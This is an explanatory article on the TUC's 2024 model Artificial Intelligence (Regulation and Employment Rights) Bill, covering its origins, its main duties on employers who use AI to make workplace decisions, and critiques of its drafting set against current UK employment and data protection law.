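# The Trades Union Congress AI taskforce and its draft AI employment bill

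## The TUC, its AI taskforce and the law it wanted to change

The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is the main federation of trade unions in the United Kingdom. It dates from 1868 and brings together 47 unions with more than 5.3 million members, according to the TUC's *What we do*. The unions differ greatly in size. UNISON, the largest, has 1,242,151 members and the National Union of Mineworkers has 211, according to the membership table in the TUC's *Congress 2026 General Council Report* (2026). The individual unions do most of the recruiting and bargaining with employers. The TUC coordinates them, trains their workplace representatives and campaigns for changes in the law. Its rules oblige its General Council, which governs it between annual congresses, to "initiate such legislation as Congress may direct".

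On 18 April 2024 the TUC published the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), a draft law on employers' use of artificial intelligence (AI). It is a model bill, meaning a full legal text that any government may adopt, and it has no force unless Parliament passes it. It follows the format of a parliamentary bill, opening with the formula by which the King enacts a law with the consent of the Lords and Commons, and has 52 sections and four schedules. The explanatory notes at the back call it an "Act" throughout and include a bracketed reminder to add the name of the sponsoring government department. Labour promised its own AI bill in its 2024 election manifesto, but the TUC reported in August 2026 that this had not materialised.

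### From a survey of workers to a draft law

The bill deals with algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, such as screening applicants, allocating shifts or rating performance. The TUC began its work on the subject by surveying workers. *Technology managing people*, the resulting report, found that 22 per cent of respondents had experience of technology making or informing decisions about absence, 15 per cent about ratings and 14 per cent about the allocation of work. Only 28 per cent were comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work.

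The TUC thought the tools were far more widespread than this, because 89 per cent of respondents answered "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether their employer might be using them without their knowledge. That figure is good evidence of how little workers knew, but not of how common the tools were, because someone whose employer used no AI could honestly have answered "not sure".

This report came out on 30 November 2020, although the bill's explanatory notes date it and two others to March 2021. The correct date appears in the second report, *Technology Managing People* (Allen and Masters, 2021), a legal analysis that the TUC commissioned from Robin Allen and Dee Masters, barristers at Cloisters chambers who together run the AI Law Consultancy. They worked through four case studies and considered what existing law could do for the workers in each. In one, an employer's online tool counted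 keystrokes per hour and, once staff were working from home in the pandemic, photographed them by webcam every ten minutes. Another concerned online job advertising that marginalised women. Allen and Masters concluded that existing law could meet some of the concerns if people knew it better and used it, but that there were significant gaps elsewhere.

Allen and Masters made 17 recommendations, which outline much of the 2024 bill. They wanted workers to have a right to a personalised explanation of "high risk" decisions and a right to ask a human to review them. Employers would have to consult unions before deploying "high risk" systems, and the burden of proof would be reversed in discrimination claims that challenge those systems. The bill's right to disconnect from work outside working hours is recommendation 10. Allen and Masters also asked that trade agreements should not shield algorithms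 from scrutiny, but the bill has no section on this. The bill bans the detrimental use of emotion recognition, which is not among the 17 recommendations.

The third report was a short manifesto, the TUC's *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution* (2021), which turned the legal analysis into values and political demands. Its first proposal was to target "high-risk" decisions, and the bill follows the same approach. In *AI must be used to benefit workers* (2021), published on LabourList the same day, the TUC called some of the demands red lines. One was that employers should use AI for important decisions about people only if those decisions are easy to explain and understand.

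The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a leading business lobby, replied on 25 March 2021 with *Our response to the TUC's AI at work report*. The CBI's director of innovation, Felicity Burch, accepted that AI could be used for "life-changing" decisions and said it was crucial to have the right legal framework. She did not say whether the existing framework was the right one, which was the point at issue.

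Two years later, the government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed a set of principles with no statutory force. According to Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms* (2023), Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, called its commitments "vague and flimsy" and complained that regulators lacked the resources to do their jobs. She also said that a data protection bill then before Parliament would weaken important protections. Two of the people who would produce the TUC's own bill, Allen and Gina Neff, spoke at a TUC conference on 18 April 2023. Neff directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge.

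### The taskforce and its advisory committee

The TUC launched its AI taskforce on 4 September 2023, the week before its annual congress. In its announcement, the TUC warned that the labour market risked "turning into a wild west" without regulation. It promised an expert-drafted bill for early 2024 and said it would lobby to make it law.

Bell and Neff co-chaired the taskforce. Allen and Masters drafted the text with help from colleagues at Cloisters, and the Minderoo Centre acted as secretariat. This small working group had a much larger special advisory committee. Its members came from five unions (Community, the CWU, GMB, Prospect and USDAW) and from universities and research bodies including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Others came from the British Computer Society, techUK (which represents technology companies) and the CIPD (the professional body for human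 resources managers). The launch announcement listed four MPs from three parties as members: David Davis, Darren Jones, Mick Whitley and Chris Stephens.

The committee met on 21 September 2023, 23 November 2023 and 6 February 2024. According to a TUC background paper, members received the latest draft before each meeting and could comment in writing or at the meeting, after which the AI Law Consultancy amended the text and sent it round again. The unions in the TUC's AI working group saw the same papers. The drafters finished on 20 February 2024, and the TUC's Executive Committee approved the bill for publication on 5 March. Members therefore had a draft by their first meeting, 17 days after the launch, which suggests that the committee refined a design the TUC had largely settled in 2021.

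Membership of the committee did not mean endorsement of the bill. The TUC states in the background paper that the policy in the bill is its own and that nobody should attribute it to the committee's organisations unless they have said so explicitly. The presence of techUK and the CIPD therefore doesn't show that industry and personnel managers had agreed to the bill, although the launch announcement used the phrase "wide-ranging coalition". The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a partial exception, since it calls itself a co-producer of the bill, together with the TUC and the AI Law Consultancy, in its *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024).

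The TUC published the bill with a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults, carried out on 4 and 5 April 2024. Of those polled, 69 per cent thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI, 77 per cent opposed using AI to make hiring decisions and 86 per cent opposed using it to make firing decisions. As the TUC reports them, the last two results concern AI making the decision, so they are weaker evidence of views on software that advises a manager. The bill also covers such software, which is the harder legal problem.

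### Employment and equality law

A worker in Great Britain who wants to challenge a decision that involved AI must bring a claim under laws that Parliament mostly wrote with human managers in mind. The claims available depend first on the person's status. An employee is someone with a contract of employment. The wider category of "worker" also includes people who personally do work for someone else, unless that person is a client or customer of their business. A self-employed accountant with her own clients is neither. The bill copies these definitions from the Employment Rights Act 1996 and adds a third category, the jobseeker, because many people now keep online profiles that recruiters' software can sift before they have applied for a job.

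Only employees can claim unfair dismissal. The employer must have a fair reason for dismissing them and must act reasonably in relying on it. An employee who thinks the employer failed to do so can go to an employment tribunal, the specialist court for rights at work. An employee needs two years' service to bring an ordinary claim. This falls to six months on 1 January 2027, when the cap on compensatory awards also ends, according to the government's guidance, *Unfair dismissal rights*. Even then, someone whose employer relies on a faulty algorithm to dismiss them in the first few months of a job will usually be unable to claim unfair dismissal.

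The Equality Act 2010 is broader, because it protects job applicants as well as people in work and applies from the first day. It forbids employers to treat people worse because of characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where an employer applies the same rule to everyone but the rule puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. A recruitment tool that is not given an applicant's sex can still discriminate indirectly, for example by marking down career gaps.

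Discrimination by software is hard to prove. A claimant must first establish facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination before the employer has to show that there was none. A rejected applicant seldom knows how the software scored her, let alone how it scored everyone else. Allen and Masters point out that this secrecy can help her, because the European Court of Justice held in *Danfoss*, a case about pay, that a court may sometimes infer discrimination from a lack of transparency. But in the later case of *Meister* it found no right to see the undisclosed material. The claimant may therefore have to sue before she finds out whether she has a case, and Allen and Masters expected this to deter many people.

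### Automated decisions in data protection law

Data protection law comes closest to regulating AI at work directly. Until February 2026 the key provision was Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the general data protection regulation that the UK kept after leaving the European Union. Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer relying on the contract or consent exception had to let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

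The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Ministers brought the change fully into force on 5 February 2026 through *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), which leaves earlier decisions under the old safeguards. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer may now take a significant decision by wholly automated means without relying on an exception. The main remaining restriction covers especially sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership.

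In return, the employer must provide safeguards by telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they can change which decisions are covered without a new Act.

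### The gap the TUC saw

Under both the old law and the new, these safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. Allen and Masters identified this as a central weakness in 2021. An employer had to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" only if the decision fell within Article 22, which did not cover decisions with human involvement. Much workplace AI produces a score, a ranking or an alert, and a manager then decides. In these cases, the employer must still handle personal data fairly and lawfully under the rest of data protection law, but the specific rights to an explanation and a human review do not apply.

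Even where Article 22 did apply, Allen and Masters thought it offered too little to someone facing discipline or dismissal. European guidance at the time gave the example of a lender that rejects a loan application and explains in general terms the main factors behind its credit scores. The lender did not have to explain why that particular applicant had failed.

The 2025 reform did not change the boundary between automated decisions and those with meaningful human involvement. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, says the new wording clarifies a position it already held. Employers may either involve a human meaningfully, which takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, or automate it fully with the safeguards.

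The gap is probably narrower than the TUC's argument implies, at least in recruitment. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed that many of the tools were making them, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Human involvement is meaningful only if the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority and competence to change it, so merely approving the software's recommendation does not count. Many employers who believe the rules don't apply to them are therefore already covered, and the problem for their applicants is enforcement more than missing law.

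The data protection safeguards do not apply when a manager exercises real judgement, even if an AI system influences her decision. The bill's explanatory notes give the example of a large bank whose AI system ranks employees by performance. A manager with authority to move people up or down the list then uses it to set their bonuses. The ranking may have shaped everything she did, and the employees may never learn how the ranking was made. The bill would cover her decision because it applies to high-risk decisions "taken or supported by" an AI system.

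## What the bill would require when an employer uses AI

Most of the bill's duties apply only to "high-risk decision-making". This means using an AI system to make or support an employer's decision about an employee, worker or jobseeker, when the decision could have legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

### When the duties apply

Section 3 uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, as updated in November 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The bill adds a list of typical functions, including generating text and translating languages. A system still counts as AI if humans are involved.

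Section 5 covers any decision, including a decision not to act, that an AI system takes or supports. It sets no minimum level of support, so it covers a manager who gives a software score a little weight as well as one who follows it blindly. It also covers profiling, meaning the use of AI to evaluate people or make predictions about them. The bill takes this concept from the UK GDPR but omits the word "automated". Section 5 excludes services that the employer also provides to the public, so the bill does not apply if a lender's AI system refuses a loan to an employee who applied as an ordinary customer.

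Under section 6, a decision is high-risk if it has the "capacity or potential" to produce legal or similarly significant effects. Schedule 2 lists 12 kinds of activity that the bill presumes to be high-risk, including recruitment, pay, working hours, performance assessment, discipline and dismissal. The last item extends to "other acts or omissions consequential to employment", which could cover almost anything an employer does that affects its staff. To rebut the presumption, the employer must prove that the decision is not high-risk.

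In one example from the TUC's explanatory notes, a large supermarket chain uses AI to analyse footfall and the weather, and sets shift times and staff numbers accordingly. The bill would cover this system even though it uses none of the employees' own data. The bill therefore reaches further than data protection law, which does not apply to a shift planner that handles no personal data. In another example, a bottle factory uses AI to decide how many bottles to make each month, without any effect on shifts. The bill would not cover this, because the factory is making no decision about workers. If the factory began to set shifts from the same forecast, the bill would presumably apply.

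Another example shows how the duties fit together. A long-standing employee had many stress-related absences during a difficult period, then recovered and kept up excellent attendance. Her employer's absence-management system monitors attendance, automatically triggers each stage of the absence procedure, and treats unauthorised absence as a disciplinary matter. When she had to take more time off, her GP provided a fit note, a doctor's confirmation that someone is unfit for work. The system failed to process the note correctly, and she received a final written warning.

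The notes list this as high-risk decision-making, and a disciplinary warning clearly falls within Schedule 2. It is less clear whether the system counts as AI. If it only counts absences and issues a warning at a fixed number, it may not "infer" anything, and the notes would not be part of the Act. An employer could therefore argue that the TUC's own example falls outside section 3. The steps below assume that a tribunal would reject this argument.

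### Before the system is switched on

Section 14 forbids high-risk decision-making until the employer has carried out a Workplace AI Risk Assessment, or WAIRA. The employer must describe the system, its purpose, the data it will use, the logic behind its decisions and its value chain, meaning the steps in building it, from collecting training data to testing. An employer that buys its software would need the supplier's help to describe the value chain. The employer must then assess the risks to people's rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law. It must also explain how it will monitor accuracy and set out measures to eliminate the risks. The employer may omit any item that it is not "reasonably practicable" to include.

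In the sickness absence case, a careful WAIRA would have covered how a fit note reaches the system and what happens when one goes missing. It should also have noted that someone with frequent stress-related absences may be disabled, which makes a wrong warning an equality risk as well as an administrative error.

The employer must repeat the WAIRA at least every 12 months. Later versions must also cover how often the system made inaccurate decisions, its effect on groups protected by equality law, any harm it caused and how often a decision changed after a human reconsidered it. In the notes' example, a warehouse uses AI to generate alerts about unsafe behaviour. After a year, a manager checks 10 per cent of the alerts against CCTV, records the share that were wrong and looks at whether some groups were wrongly flagged more often. A similar check on the absence system would probably have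 found other missing fit notes, though perhaps months after the warnings.

The bill sets no standard that a system must meet, so an employer could record serious risks, list some measures against them and still use the system. Section 14 also leaves changes made to a system between annual assessments to government guidance, which is a weakness because suppliers update software often.

The notes acknowledge earlier proposals for such assessments, including those of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body. In June 2025 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar duty in the House of Lords as an amendment to the government's Employment Rights Bill, according to the institute's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025). Members table probing amendments mainly to make ministers explain their position.

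Under section 15, the employer must take account of the concerns of affected employees and workers at least a month before high-risk decision-making begins. It must share the WAIRA with them, listen to their concerns, which may include the loss of "human connection" with the employer, and discuss how to remove or modify any adverse features. It must repeat this process every 12 months. In the absence case, staff who already had trouble submitting fit notes could have raised it at this stage. The employer would have had to listen, but section 15 does not require it to change the system or explain why it has not.

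### After a decision

Section 16 requires the employer to keep a register of the AI systems it uses for high-risk decisions. Workers, employees and jobseekers must be able to consult it. The register must state what kinds of decision each system contributes to, why the employer uses it, what type of data it processes and when the employer carried out any WAIRA. The employer has three months from first use to add a system, so a tool could contribute to an applicant's rejection before it appears in the register.

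The bill does not require an employer to tell an individual that AI contributed to a decision about her. The TUC said at the launch that one of the bill's goals is for people to know when AI is used to make important decisions about them, but the register meets that goal only for people who check it. Data protection rules go further for solely automated decisions, requiring the employer to inform the person.

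The employee with the final warning could look up the absence system and then ask for a personalised explanation under section 17, which covers any high-risk decision that is, or is likely to be, to the person's detriment. She has three months from learning of the decision to ask in writing, and the employer must reply within 28 days, free of charge and in terms she can readily understand. A useful reply would show that the system had recorded her absence as unauthorised, and she could then point to the fit note.

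Section 17 does not quite guarantee a worker an explanation of how her employer reached a decision. It requires the explanation to "address how the decision affects" her personally, and the law firm Linklaters repeats this narrower wording in its article *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* The bill's notes show that the drafters wanted the explanation to cover how the decision was made. In one example, a call-centre employee who suspects that the software always gives her difficult callers has a right to know how it allocates work to her. A tribunal would probably read "explanation" to include the reasons for a decision, but the bill could ask for them explicitly.

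Section 18 gives her a right to human reconsideration. She has six months to ask for it, and the employer must again respond in writing within 28 days. The person who reconsiders the warning must have suitable training, be able to discuss the facts and reasons with her, and have the power to change the decision. The bill does not require this person to be independent of whoever made the original decision, or to give reasons for upholding it.

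If she asks for reconsideration first, she could lose her right to an explanation, because the employer does not have to explain a decision it has already reconsidered. If she waits for the explanation before asking for reconsideration, the two steps can take eight weeks. The bill does not suspend the warning in the meantime, so another error by the same system could put her job at risk.

Existing law might already help her at this stage. If no manager was meaningfully involved in the warning, the data protection safeguards let her contest it and obtain human intervention. The bill would add more protection for a colleague whose manager had properly considered the system's recommendation before issuing the warning. It would also newly require the assessment and consultation that might have prevented both warnings.

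### What unions would receive

Section 38 gives a union the right to data that an employer collects about its members and uses, or proposes to use, for AI decision-making. The right applies even if the decisions are not high-risk or the employer does not recognise the union for bargaining. The employer has two months to provide the data, which can cover at most the 52 weeks before the request. It must anonymise the data unless the members agree otherwise in writing, and any member can opt out. According to the TUC's background paper, *The AI Bill project* (2024), this would do much to correct the imbalance of power over data at work.

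In the absence case, the union could ask for members' attendance records and look for a pattern of absences wrongly marked as unauthorised. This might show that one employee's complaint reflects a fault affecting many people. However, the right seems to cover mainly the system's inputs. Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI* describes it as a right to the same data that the AI system would receive. To find out whether a system treats some members worse than others, a union also needs its scores and decisions, and it is doubtful whether an employer "collects" those. The employer also has to know who the union's members are before it can extract their data. In a small workplace, even anonymous records may be easy to trace to individuals.

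Section 39 adds a duty of collective consultation, modelled on the existing duty to consult over certain redundancies. An employer that proposes to use AI for high-risk decisions must consult the representatives of affected employees at least a month beforehand and every 12 months afterwards. If it recognises an independent union for those employees, it must consult that union. Otherwise it must consult elected or appointed employee representatives. The employer must give the representatives a copy of the register and, in writing, much the same information as a WAIRA contains.

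The employer must consult "with a view to reaching agreement". This is stronger than the section 15 duty to listen, because an employer that had already made up its mind would not be complying. But the employer can go ahead if genuine consultation ends in disagreement, and neither duty gives staff or unions a veto. Labour used almost the same words when it promised consultation and negotiation on surveillance technologies, a promise the TUC quotes in *Make Work Pay*.

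### Who each duty leaves out

The duties protect different groups:

| Duty | Employees | Other workers | Jobseekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIRA (s14) | Assessed and shared | Assessed and shared | Assessed, not shared |
| Direct consultation (s15) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Register (s16) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation (s17) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reconsideration (s18) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data for unions (s38) | Union members | Union members | Unclear |
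| Collective consultation (s39) | Yes | No | No |

Although recruitment is the first item in Schedule 2, an employer that uses AI only to screen outside applicants may have nobody to consult, because both consultation duties concern existing staff. Applicants can find out from the register that a workplace AI risk assessment (WAIRA) exists, but they have no right to read it.

Section 39 also excludes workers who are not employees, including many people who work through apps. In its 2026 evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the TUC named gig workers and creative workers as particularly vulnerable. Gig workers who count as workers would still have direct consultation and the individual rights, but a freelance illustrator in business on her own account would have none of these.

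Ministers could remove or modify the duties in sections 14 to 18 and section 38 for employers with fewer than ten employees. This is meant to spare very small firms, but the threshold counts only employees, so a delivery company with nine employees and several hundred couriers classed as workers would qualify unless ministers worded the exemption more narrowly.

### Replacing a job with AI

The bill probably does not cover a decision to replace a worker with AI. Section 5 applies to decisions that AI takes or supports, and directors may decide to buy software that will do the work of a customer service team without using AI to make that decision. The bill would apply if they then used AI to rank the team for redundancy, or if they had asked a chatbot which posts to cut. Workers who lost their jobs for the same reason could therefore have different rights, depending on whether their employer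 used AI to plan the cuts.

The bill has this limit because it grew out of a project on algorithmic management. Job losses have since become a larger part of the TUC's case. Its 2026 evidence cites a King's College London study that found that firms highly exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average and junior positions by 5.8 per cent. The TUC asks the government to enact the bill's provisions, but these alone would leave employers as free as they are now to automate work. It has separate demands on displacement, such as a statutory right to bargain over new technology and better support for people who have to change jobs.

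### Does the definition cover too much?

In *Is the UK's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation sustainable?*, the law firm CMS calls the bill's definition of high-risk broad and says the duties could bring a substantial administrative burden. The bill's wording supports this. For example, a manager might use translation software to read a foreign applicant's reference. Translation is on the bill's list of AI functions, recruitment is on its list of high-risk activities, and the translation supports her decision. On a literal reading, her employer would need a WAIRA and an entry in the register before she could use the software.

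The bill's broad definition is defensible. The notes exclude a process that is "simply automated, routine, low impact and nothing more", such as filtering data in a spreadsheet. A single WAIRA can cover all the decisions that a system contributes to. Ministers can also publish guidance on what is not high-risk, which, according to the notes, might cover routine decisions under close human control or processes that the employer has agreed with a union. A narrower definition would let an employer avoid the duties by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends.

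This reply justifies including software that advises a manager, but not every trivial use. The exclusion for routine processes appears only in the notes. The employer's right to rebut the presumption is of little use in recruitment or discipline, where nearly every decision could affect someone's rights. The problem is larger than it was in 2024 because managers now use general-purpose AI assistants for many small tasks. The drafters could have limited the duties to systems that materially influence a decision, which would still cover the bank's performance rankings and the absence system.

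### Systems that nobody can explain

The bill may also require least from the employers whose systems are hardest to understand. Section 17 does not apply if it is "not reasonably practicable" to give an explanation. In the notes' example, a jobseeker wants to know why he has never seen an advertisement for a nursing role. Software chooses who sees the advertisement by analysing data on more than a million people. According to the notes, the employer could not reasonably find out whether he was one of them or why the software did not choose him, so he gets no explanation. In 2021 the TUC wanted employers to use AI for important decisions only if those decisions were easy to explain, but the bill does not require this.

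The best defence of the exception is that Parliament should not require the impossible, and that the employer cannot simply assert that an explanation is impracticable, because section 19 requires it to show that it complied with its duties. Regulations could define what is practicable, and a tribunal might expect an employer to have asked its supplier for help. The notes suggest that a tribunal could recommend that an employer stop using a system whose main parameters it cannot explain. But a tribunal can recommend this only after finding a breach. An employer that can rely on the exception has not breached section 17, so the jobseeker would need another ground, such as discrimination.

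Section 18(8), which removes the right to human reconsideration in the same circumstances, is much harder to defend. A person who cannot find out why a system marked her down has more need of a human to review her case. The exception may be a drafting slip, because it refers to providing an explanation, which is the subject of section 17, and other wording in section 18 also seems to come from there. Even so, an employer could rely on it as it stands. Parliament could delete it without requiring anyone to do the impossible, because a manager can read a fit note and withdraw a warning without knowing how the software works.

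## Discrimination, dismissal and enforcement in the bill

Section 25 of the bill would extend the Equality Act's recruitment rules to jobseekers, so that the rules cover how an employer finds people and who sees its advertisements. The TUC's explanatory notes give a second nursing example, in which a recruitment agent's software classes only women as likely to be interested in the work, so a man looking for a nursing job never sees the advertisement. He would have no right to an explanation, but the bill would make it easier for him to sue the employer or its agent.

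### Who has to prove discrimination

At present, a claimant must establish facts that point to discrimination before the employer has to disprove it. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of a man of Chinese ethnic origin whose employer refuses him an interview for promotion but interviews white colleagues with less experience and fewer qualifications. An appeal tribunal held in 2017 that the Act had removed this requirement, but the Supreme Court has since ruled that the Act did not change the law on this point, as At Work Partnership reports.

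Section 29 would remove the first step in cases about AI. If a claimant alleges that an employer discriminated "as a result of reliance on" an AI system, the tribunal must find against the employer unless the employer proves that neither it nor the system discriminated. The TUC argues that people should not lose their claims simply because a system is too opaque for them to examine.

An allegation is enough to reverse the burden of proof. In one example from the notes, software that monitors internal messages flags a conversation between a white employee and a black employee, without blaming either. Their manager disciplines only the black employee, because of race. The black employee doesn't know the manager's reason and blames the software. The employer can prove that the software did not discriminate, but not that the manager didn't, so it fails to discharge the burden even though the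 discrimination was entirely human. If a colleague had reported the same conversation, the employee would have had to prove the initial facts himself.

Claimants would therefore have a reason to allege reliance on AI whenever it might have played a part. The bill could have avoided this by requiring claimants to show that the employer used an AI system in reaching the decision. The bill's register of AI systems would often provide that evidence.

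### The employer's defence

An employer that cannot disprove discrimination may still have a defence if it meets three conditions. It must not have created or modified the AI system. It must have audited the system for discrimination at each stage of the value chain before using it for high-risk decisions. It must have had safeguards to remove the risk of discrimination after the audit, including monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.

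The defence succeeds in the notes' example, where a woman complains that she often gets inferior projects because of her sex. Her employer bought software to put together project teams and can't explain its choices. But the employer audited the software before letting it choose teams without human review, and assesses each year how it affects groups protected by equality law.

The employer's defence fails in the case of a manager who dismisses a junior employee after considering five factors, one of which is an AI tool's output. The employer cannot show that either the tool or the manager was free of discrimination. It had audited the tool and made managers record their reasons, but it loses because it did not monitor this safeguard by checking that the reasons were clear and non-discriminatory.

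The woman in the first example could be worse off under the bill than she is today. Employers already have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent discrimination, but the wording reproduced by the law firm Weightmans concerns acts by employees, and software is not an employee. If she had figures showing that women repeatedly got worse projects, a tribunal could already require her employer to explain them, and an employer with no explanation would probably lose. Under the bill, that employer could win by relying on its audit. An employer that found the pattern in its annual assessment and did nothing would struggle to show adequate safeguards, so the claimants most at risk are those whose disadvantage the assessment missed.

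The bill preserves any claim a worker has against others in the value chain, such as the company that sold the software to her employer. But it doesn't create any new claims against them, and the software company may have no duties to her under the Equality Act.

Law firms focused on what the defence would do for employers. Linklaters wrote that it was intended to promote thorough checks before employers adopt a system, and CMS thought it might give "some relief" to those worried about the reversed burden. It is doubtful how much relief it would give, because auditing every stage includes the acquisition of training data and the choice of model, which a customer can rarely inspect. Section 40 would require tribunals to consider whether an approved body has certified the system and whether the employer followed guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that oversees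 equality law. Certification and guidance could make the audit manageable, but the Commission would first have to write the guidance and ministers would have to identify which certification counts.

An employer that has modified an AI system cannot use the defence. The bill does not define "modify", and it lists configuration among the stages of building a system, so adjusting how a recruitment tool weights qualifications may count. Section 40 also rules out the defence if the employer uses a system for a purpose it did not originally envisage. A firm that bought a general-purpose AI assistant to draft letters and later used it to sift applications could not use the defence, even if it had checked the results carefully.

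### Managers who relied on the tool

People can also bring discrimination claims against the individual who made the decision. Under Part 8 of the Equality Act, an employee is not personally liable if the employer told him that the act was lawful and he reasonably relied on this. Tribunals have no discretion to excuse an employee who meets the conditions for liability, according to 11KBW's *Liability of authorities and individuals*, a barristers' note on the 2024 case of *Baldwin v Cleves School*.

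Section 27 of the bill would protect any employee who "relied to any extent" on AI decision-making that the employer had deployed. The TUC reasons that the employer is best placed to remove the risk. This makes sense for a manager who has to use a pay tool and cannot see how it works. But the section has no test of reasonableness. In one example, an employer warns a manager that a promotion tool is untested and that he should follow its recommendation only if he is confident in it. According to the notes, he cannot be liable. The manager who weighed five factors would also avoid liability, even if his own prejudice accounted for the other four.

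In the notes' example of the flagged conversation, the manager remains liable because the discriminatory decision was his alone. But he acted on an alert from the software, and the bill's definition of decision-making includes decisions that AI merely supports, so he could argue that he relied on it to some extent. The employer's defence succeeds because it had taken steps to prevent such conduct. If the manager's argument also succeeded, an employee who had suffered deliberate racial discrimination would have no claim against either of them. Limiting section 27 to reasonable reliance would solve most of the problem.

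### Emotion recognition

Section 21 bans high-risk decision-making that uses emotion recognition if it is, or might reasonably be expected to be, to a person's detriment. The ban covers AI that infers people's attention, emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. The notes' examples are a tool that uses expression and body language to assess whether someone is likely to be committing fraud, and one that checks whether employees are paying attention to online training. Software that infers mood from the wording of emails would probably fall outside the ban, because wording alone is not biometric data.

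Employers already use emotion recognition in recruitment and to assess wellbeing, according to Linklaters, which also notes concerns that it works less well for minority ethnic groups. The firm describes the bill's ban as aligned with the one in the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits emotion inference in the workplace except for medical and safety purposes. The EU ban is broader because it applies whether or not the result harms anyone, while the bill would allow an employer to measure morale from employees' faces if it made no detrimental decision as a result. The two bans differ less in recruitment, because a tool that ranks applicants by apparent enthusiasm always puts some of them at a disadvantage.

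A company that breaks the EU ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the bill, the affected person would instead have to bring a claim for compensation. The bill reverses the burden of proof for claims about risk assessments and explanations, but not for these claims, so she would also have to prove that the employer used the technology to her detriment.

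### Dismissal from the first day

Section 33 makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it is "unfair reliance on high-risk decision-making". The right applies from an employee's first day. The employer must show that the decision-making was fair, and the tribunal must examine how far the employer complied with the bill's other duties, such as carrying out a WAIRA and reconsidering decisions on request. The employee could also ask for interim relief, a temporary order that can keep the contract in force until the tribunal decides the case.

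In the notes' example, an employer dismisses someone after six months for repeated misconduct, relying on three warnings issued by an AI tool. The employee had asked for a human to reconsider the warnings, but no one did. When the TUC published the bill, this employee would have been 18 months short of the service needed for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. From January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces the required service from two years to six months, as DLA Piper's *Revised timeline for implementation of the Employment Rights Act 2025* sets out. In July 2025, ministers were still promising protection from day one in the UK government's *Implementing the Employment Rights Bill* (2025). Section 33 would now matter most to people in their first six months, when employers often decide whether to keep them.

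The wording of section 33 may defeat its purpose. Employers dismiss people for misconduct or poor performance, even when they use software to assess it. The employer in the example would argue that its reason was misconduct, so section 33 did not apply. The drafters could have answered this argument by making a dismissal unfair whenever the employer relied unfairly on AI in deciding to dismiss.

### The right to disconnect

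Section 31 would forbid employers to require employees to work, or to monitor or answer work messages, outside their normal hours. The only exceptions would be a genuine emergency or a collective or workforce agreement. An employee could claim up to a day's pay for each day of breach, and dismissing someone for refusing to read emails in the evening would be automatically unfair from the first day of employment. The section is based on text proposed by the think tank Autonomy.

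Lawyers doubted that this belonged in an AI bill. Taylor Wessing's *Law, AI and the workplace* (2024) called it somewhat tangential. CMS found it incongruous at first, but pointed out that workers had told the TUC in 2020 that they were concerned about technology that monitored their working time. That is a reason to regulate monitoring, but not a reason for an AI bill to govern a manager's emails, which don't require AI.

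The section also has drafting problems. It defines "agreed working hours" but restricts work outside "normal working hours", which it does not define, so it is unclear whether an employer could require overtime already in the contract. The notes mention employees who have "signed an opt out", but the section does not provide for an individual opt-out.

Before the 2024 election, Labour planned its own "right to switch off". According to Reed Smith's *AI in the workplace*, this was narrower than the TUC's because it would have let employers and workers agree their own policies or contract terms. The law firm gave this difference as an example of why Parliament was unlikely to enact the TUC's bill as drafted, even if a new government decided to legislate. The Employment Rights Act 2025 contains no right to switch off.

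### Tribunals and regulators

Most enforcement would depend on individuals bringing claims in employment tribunals. The bill allows six months to bring a claim for a breach of its new duties, or longer if the tribunal considers it just and equitable. When deciding whether to allow more time, the tribunal must consider how visible the employer's failure was and whether the claimant or a union had tried to settle the matter without legal action. Six months was twice the usual limit in 2024. It has been the limit for most tribunal claims since 1 October 2026, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), so the bill's six-month limit now adds little.

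A tribunal could award compensation, including for injury to feelings. It could also recommend that the employer take steps, such as retraining staff or publishing its criteria for promotion, within a period of up to 52 weeks. If the employer culpably failed to follow a recommendation, the tribunal would have to award further compensation.

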